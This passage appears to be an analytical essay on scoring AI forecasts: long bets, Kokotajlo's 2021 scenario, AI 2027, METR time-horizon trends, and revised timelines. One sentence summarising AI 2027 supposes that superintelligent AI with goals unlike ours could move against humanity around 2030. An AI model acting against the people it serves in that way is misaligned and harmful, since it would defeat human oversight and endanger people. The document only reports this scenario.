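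The bet will have run for about 10,100 days by the end of 2029. Had it lasted 5,000 days, Kapor would have won in December 2015.

### What other bets add

In January 2023, ChatGPT got a D on a midterm exam set by the economist Bryan Caplan. Caplan then bet Matthew Barnett, who wrote the Metaculus question on general AI, that no AI would get As on five of six of Caplan's exams by January 2029. GPT-4 got an A two months after ChatGPT's D, almost six years before the deadline, and Caplan acknowledged that he would probably lose.

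In June 2022 Scott Alexander bet one of his readers that within three years AI would be able to draw complicated scenes correctly, such as an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick. He declared victory after three months, but withdrew the claim after readers objected that the pictures weren't good enough. He won in 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-4o could draw what he had asked for.

The sceptic did badly in both bets, which fits the surveys' record on text and images. But two bets can't show how often sceptics lose, especially since people write more about bets with surprising results. Neither bet was about AGI or ran for anything like 5,000 days.

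A bet mostly adds discipline. Each side has an interest in precise wording, because the other will use any gap in it, and one of them eventually has to admit being wrong. A bet reveals less about the probabilities each side has in mind. Someone who accepts even odds could think their chance of winning is 51% or 99%, so if Kurzweil wins, we still won't know how well calibrated he was.

Few bets last a decade. The Long Now Foundation opened a website for such bets in April 2002, but *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* says that it never became very popular. The site allows only even odds, and the bettors don't get their stakes back. One success was the investor Warren Buffett's bet that an ordinary stock index would beat a selection of hedge funds over the ten years from 2008. His opponent, Ted Seides, conceded in May 2017. Everyone could look up the index every day, so the result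 was clear, whereas people betting on AGI could easily disagree about whether it had arrived.

Another of Caplan's bets avoids the problem of collecting the winnings by paying one side in advance. In January 2017 he paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. This amounts to a loan at a real interest rate of about 5.5% a year, when the American government was paying about 1%. At the government's rate, Yudkowsky breaks even if the chance of the world ending by 2030 is about 43%. It is unclear whether he believed the chance was that high, because he said he hoped to exploit Caplan's record of winning bets.

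## Written scenarios checked year by year: "What 2026 Looks Like" and AI 2027

Caplan's bet with Yudkowsky will provide little evidence about AI before 2030, but readers can check a forecast every year if it describes each year leading up to an event. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, wrote "What 2026 Looks Like" alone in August 2021 and AI 2027 with colleagues in April 2025. Counting from publication, the 5,000 days end in April 2035 for the first scenario and on 11 December 2038 for the second. Readers can do most of the checking much sooner, because the first scenario stops in 2026 and the second has superintelligence arriving by early 2028.

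Company leaders rarely provide such checkpoints. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a dated forecast at all, but calls its lack of intermediate predictions unfortunate.

The detail also makes the whole story less likely to come true. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but specific ones are worth making even when each is improbable. A story with 20 independent claims, each 80% likely, has about a 1% chance of coming true in full. Scorers therefore count the claims that came true, or estimate how far events have progressed through the story.

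### Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario

Kokotajlo wrote the most realistic history of the next five years that he could manage, 15 months before ChatGPT's release. He gave no probabilities. These are some of the main claims:

| Year | Claim | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Excitement about AI grows | Right |
| 2023 | AI products earn back their training costs within a year or so | Right, according to a later evaluation |
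| 2024 | The largest training run uses about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Close: Grok-2 used about 3 × 10²⁵ |
| 2024 | The excitement fades and chatbots grow more slowly | Wrong |
| 2024 | The United States restricts chip exports to China | Happened in 2022 |
| 2025 | AI matches experts at the board game *Diplomacy* | Happened in 2022 |
| 2026 | AI assistants do serious paid work | Right |
| 2026 | AI companions that play video games with their users are a major product | Wrong |
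| 2026 | Powerful AI propaganda helps to split the internet into hostile territories | Mostly wrong |

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 claims about the first three years:

| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The published totals for the last two columns are 8 and 6, but a reader noticed that the rows add up to 9 and 7.

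The evaluator gave each claim 0 to 2 points for correctness and 1 to 5 for difficulty. A difficulty of 1 meant the claim was already common knowledge, and 5 meant there was no trend to base it on. Multiplying the two gives a "smartness" score out of 10. Kokotajlo averaged 1.43 for correctness and 3.37 for smartness. An earlier study had given the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov 0.82 and 2.50, but he was predicting 36 years ahead on average.

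This is better than counting hits, because a forecaster gets little credit for repeating the consensus. But one person assigned the grades in about an hour, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several after hearing from Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague. The share of claims that were right fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024. The evaluator thought Kokotajlo had done better on technology than on its effects on society, and had generally underestimated AI's capabilities.

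The claims for 2026 fit that description. Assistants do a lot of paid work, and by February Anthropic's Claude Code alone was earning at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year. Kokotajlo has said he would now emphasize video games less. He also joked that Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter and Donald Trump's founding of Truth Social might count as the splitting of the internet. The propaganda never had the effect he expected, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* had already noted. His largest error was to include nothing in his account of 2026 like the progress AI has made in mathematics.

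### AI 2027

Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027. In the scenario, AI agents are unreliable in 2025 and automate much of programming in 2026. China concentrates its AI research in mid-2026. In March 2027 the leading company has a "superhuman coder", which can do any programming task the company's best engineers can, faster and more cheaply. AI then takes over AI research, reaches superintelligence by early 2028, and automates most of the economy by about 2029. If its goals differ from ours, it could move against humanity as early as 2030.

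AI 2027 doesn't present these dates as its authors' medians. Kokotajlo's own median for the intelligence explosion, the point at which AI rapidly improves itself, moved from 2027 to 2028 during the project. Scott Alexander, who helped with the writing, described it on Astral Codex Ten as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, which implies about a one-in-five chance that AI moves at least that fast. If superintelligence arrives in 2030, the scenario's date will have been wrong, but its authors may still have been well calibrated.

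### METR's time horizon

The forecast behind the story relied heavily on METR's time horizons. METR times skilled people on software tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR runs each model about eight times on every task and fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports the 80% horizon too. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025 and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. On the same curve, it would succeed 90% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes. These are the times people need, and an AI may work much faster.

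METR found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The pace has since increased. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. By April 2026, Kokotajlo was using a doubling time of four months.

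Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the best 50% horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. The record was then about five hours. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative. Even at the old pace of doubling every seven months, a 12-hour horizon in early February would grow to about 35 hours by the end of December.

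But the 12-hour figure had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because Opus 4.6 could already do nearly all the test's tasks. METR had few long tasks and had often guessed how long people would need for them. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon estimate.

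Ability can grow unevenly even when the time horizon doubles at a steady pace. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for them. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Successive models whose horizons kept doubling at the same pace after passing 30 minutes must have been improving faster than before.

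The type of task matters even more. Redwood Research estimates that the 50% horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks whose results are cheap and easy to check than on METR's tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), with much longer tasks and some that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one task was to design new tests for AI, and METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

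### How much the curve decides

AI 2027 extended METR's trend until the time horizon was long enough for a superhuman coder. It forecast that each doubling would take less time than the one before, which it calls superexponential growth. A reasonable argument for this is that an AI that could do every task a person can would have no limit on its time horizon, so a curve with a constant doubling time would eventually be too slow.

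The trouble is that this kind of curve can fix the date almost by itself. Suppose the next doubling takes four months, and an AI needs a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours. The wait depends on the shape of the curve and on today's horizon:

| Horizon today | Every doubling takes four months | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 38 months | 25 months |
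| 3 minutes | 61 months | 32 months |

Cutting today's horizon by a factor of 60 delays the result by nearly two years on the steady curve but only seven months on the accelerating one, because the accelerating curve reaches infinity after 40 months whatever the starting horizon. Choosing that curve therefore determines much of the forecast, and a few years of data can't easily show which curve is right.

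In the discussion on *tdko's Shortform* (2025), by tdo, a reader argued that GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes was strong evidence against the forecasting model, because the published graph showed four hours by the end of 2025. The reader was right to doubt that any AI system would reach four hours by then. The authors later found that they had drawn the graph incorrectly. The 80% horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the model, but only 0.66 times the pace shown in the published graph. The correction answers the objection, though readers had been testing a line that the model didn't produce.

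The authors have since conceded the broader point. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledged that different views about superexponential growth lead to "vastly different predictions", and that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to full coding automation. They now prefer to forecast from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. In their simplest version, the uplift minus one doubles at a constant rate until the uplift reaches 20. Kokotajlo's figures were an uplift of 2 in August 2026 and a doubling time of five months:

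months to wait = 5 × log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 21

That gives May 2028. This method avoids the runaway curve but depends on the uplift, which nobody has measured well. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In April, Anthropic's employees estimated theirs at 4. Starting from 1.04 delays the date to spring 2030, while starting from 4 with a doubling time of three and a half months moves it up to May 2027.

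Kokotajlo found it reassuring that three methods, based on time horizons, uplift and company revenue, gave similar dates. But he chose the settings for all three, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the authors may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views. Lifland had also seen the simple uplift model's results before choosing his settings for it.

### Grading AI 2027

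The authors grade AI 2027 by "pace of progress", the speed of real events relative to the scenario. For example, AI 2027 predicted that the leading company would be worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, six months after publication, so on this measure events moved at about a third of the scenario's speed.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the pace AI 2027 predicted. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. AI 2027 also predicted that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the actual lead was at most two months.

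The 65% comes from averaging the 15 predictions by category, because seven of them concern computing power. Averaging them directly gives 75%. The blog Second Thoughts objected that the figure mostly reflected measures such as benchmarks and data centres rather than AI's real-world abilities. The measure closest to the scenario's central claim is how much AI speeds up AI research, and that uplift was only 17% of what AI 2027 had predicted. One of the scenario's authors replied that company revenue, a better sign of practical value, had since overtaken the scenario's projection.

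By August 2026 the authors estimated the pace at 70 to 90%. The table compares their expectations for 2026 with the best evidence available in early December:

| AI 2027's expectation | Position |
|---|---|
| Programming is increasingly automated in early 2026 | Right |
| China unites its AI projects in mid-2026 | No sign of this by August |
| Chinese models are about six months behind | About right: the gap was around four months |
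| The leading company can withstand organised cybercrime and disloyal staff | Not met, in the authors' view |
| The leading company earns $55 billion a year and is worth $2.5 trillion | Revenue overtook the scenario; the valuation is a little behind |
| The 80% time horizon reaches about three working weeks | Far behind on METR's test, where the record in May was about three hours |
| AI makes research on AI software 1.9 times as fast | Probably met at Anthropic |

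The Associated Press put Anthropic's value at roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day on the stock market in November, and by 4 December its shares had risen by almost another quarter. The authors think their biggest error was their forecast of public concern about AI, because the survey they had chosen to measure it showed no increase.

The authors used the pace of progress to adjust the scenario's dates. At 65% of the predicted pace, the period from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They expected computing power and staff numbers to grow more slowly, which moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. This kind of adjustment works reasonably well over a short period. A pace between 70 and 90% of the predicted one turns a two-year wait into 2.2 to 2.9 years, but a 13-year wait into 14 to 19 years, even if the pace never changes.

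### Faster progress at Anthropic

METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

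The estimate is uncertain. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that other analyses of the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Outsiders also can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is still confident that growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration.

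Within a week the AI 2027 team had changed its forecasts. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI alone was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast, which put events five months ahead of AI 2027 on this measure. The scenario's figure of 1.9 for the end of 2026 is not directly comparable, because it covers only software research. If software accounts for half of all progress and AI speeds up only that half, a 1.7-fold overall acceleration requires software research to go 2.4 times as fast, which is above the scenario's 1.9.

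The authors' median dates for coding automation had already moved back and forth:

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2030 |
| Around the end of 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The date Kokotajlo gave in April 2025 is for the intelligence explosion, and Lifland's is for the superhuman coder. The dates they gave later are for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change largely to faster growth in METR's time horizons. Metaculus forecasters also moved to later dates in 2025 and back to earlier ones in late 2026.

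In November, all the authors forecast that a superhuman AI researcher, which is harder to build than an automated coder, would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down much, so an agreement to limit training would make them hard to score.

The new evidence also counts heavily against their model. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version had given less than a 4% chance of AI speeding up progress this much by November. One of their new methods keeps only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate, which gives a median of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. This is a doubtful use of a model that had just failed a test, because the few matching futures depend on its most extreme settings. Their simpler extrapolations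 range from July 2027 to mid-2028.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worried that some people were overreacting. He also asked why they had needed METR to confirm what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. The companies' commercial interests are one good reason to wait for outside evidence.

### What 421 forecasters expected of 2025

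AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, ran a forecasting survey for 2025 with questions chosen to test a world like that of AI 2027. Epoch AI reports that 421 people took part, mostly early in their careers. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030. The table shows their median forecasts:

| Question | Starting point | Forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
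| SWE-bench Verified, programming | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

The survey's respondents predicted most of the benchmark scores well, particularly those on RE-Bench and FrontierMath. Some underestimated the Cybench score because they thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores in hacking. Their revenue forecasts were too low by almost half, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure. Revenue at the end of 2024 was actually about $6.4 billion, but even a forecast of triple that, $19 billion, would still have been too low.

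Forecasters also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings. The medians were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for biological and similar weapons. All three ratings went up, so the medians have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% each time.

The AI 2027 authors did well in an earlier round of forecasting, though some did better than others. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* ranks Jonas Vollmer 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Kokotajlo 41st out of 413, with Cotra third. Entries for the 2026 round closed on 25 January, and the results aren't out yet because the year hasn't ended.

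Lifland suggested that since the group was about right on benchmarks, HLMI might naively be on track for 2030, the group's median date. But people who expected HLMI after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected it sooner, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Some of those with later dates expected the same benchmark scores but thought the scores had less to do with replacing human workers, and a year of good benchmark forecasts can't settle that disagreement.

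### Patel, Erdil and the 2030s

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel shortened his AI forecast in November 2026. Earlier that year, he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

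Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has seen the same evidence, but his median forecast for full automation is still 2040. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. They disagree mainly about whether AI can keep improving AI with a fixed supply of chips and real-world data. Kokotajlo thinks each improvement will speed up the next one for a long time, while Erdil doubts there is enough evidence to be confident of that.

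METR's results are consistent with both views. The acceleration at Anthropic fits the early stage of such a feedback loop. But METR measured it mostly on tasks with clear answers, and choosing a research direction is closer to the judgement tasks that AI still did badly. Mathematics is a poor guide to that kind of work, because a computer can check a proof, while a research idea may take months to test.

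Waiting until 2029 will help only a little in deciding between Kokotajlo and Erdil. If Kokotajlo's figure is 50%, the evidence will favour Erdil by 1.6 to 1 if no explosion has happened by then, and Kokotajlo by 2.5 to 1 if one has. Two uneventful years should also move Erdil's median past 2040, because some of his probability before that date comes from an early explosion. The AI Futures Project said that another year of data should on average narrow its uncertainty, but could easily widen it if AI seemed further away, because the probability would spread over more years.

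Erdil also expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on the online store Steam and control robots that do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence that year, presumably expects these things too, so testing these predictions would show little about which of the two men is right. A second METR study at Anthropic would be more useful, particularly if it showed whether AI was still speeding up progress when the supply of chips was not growing.
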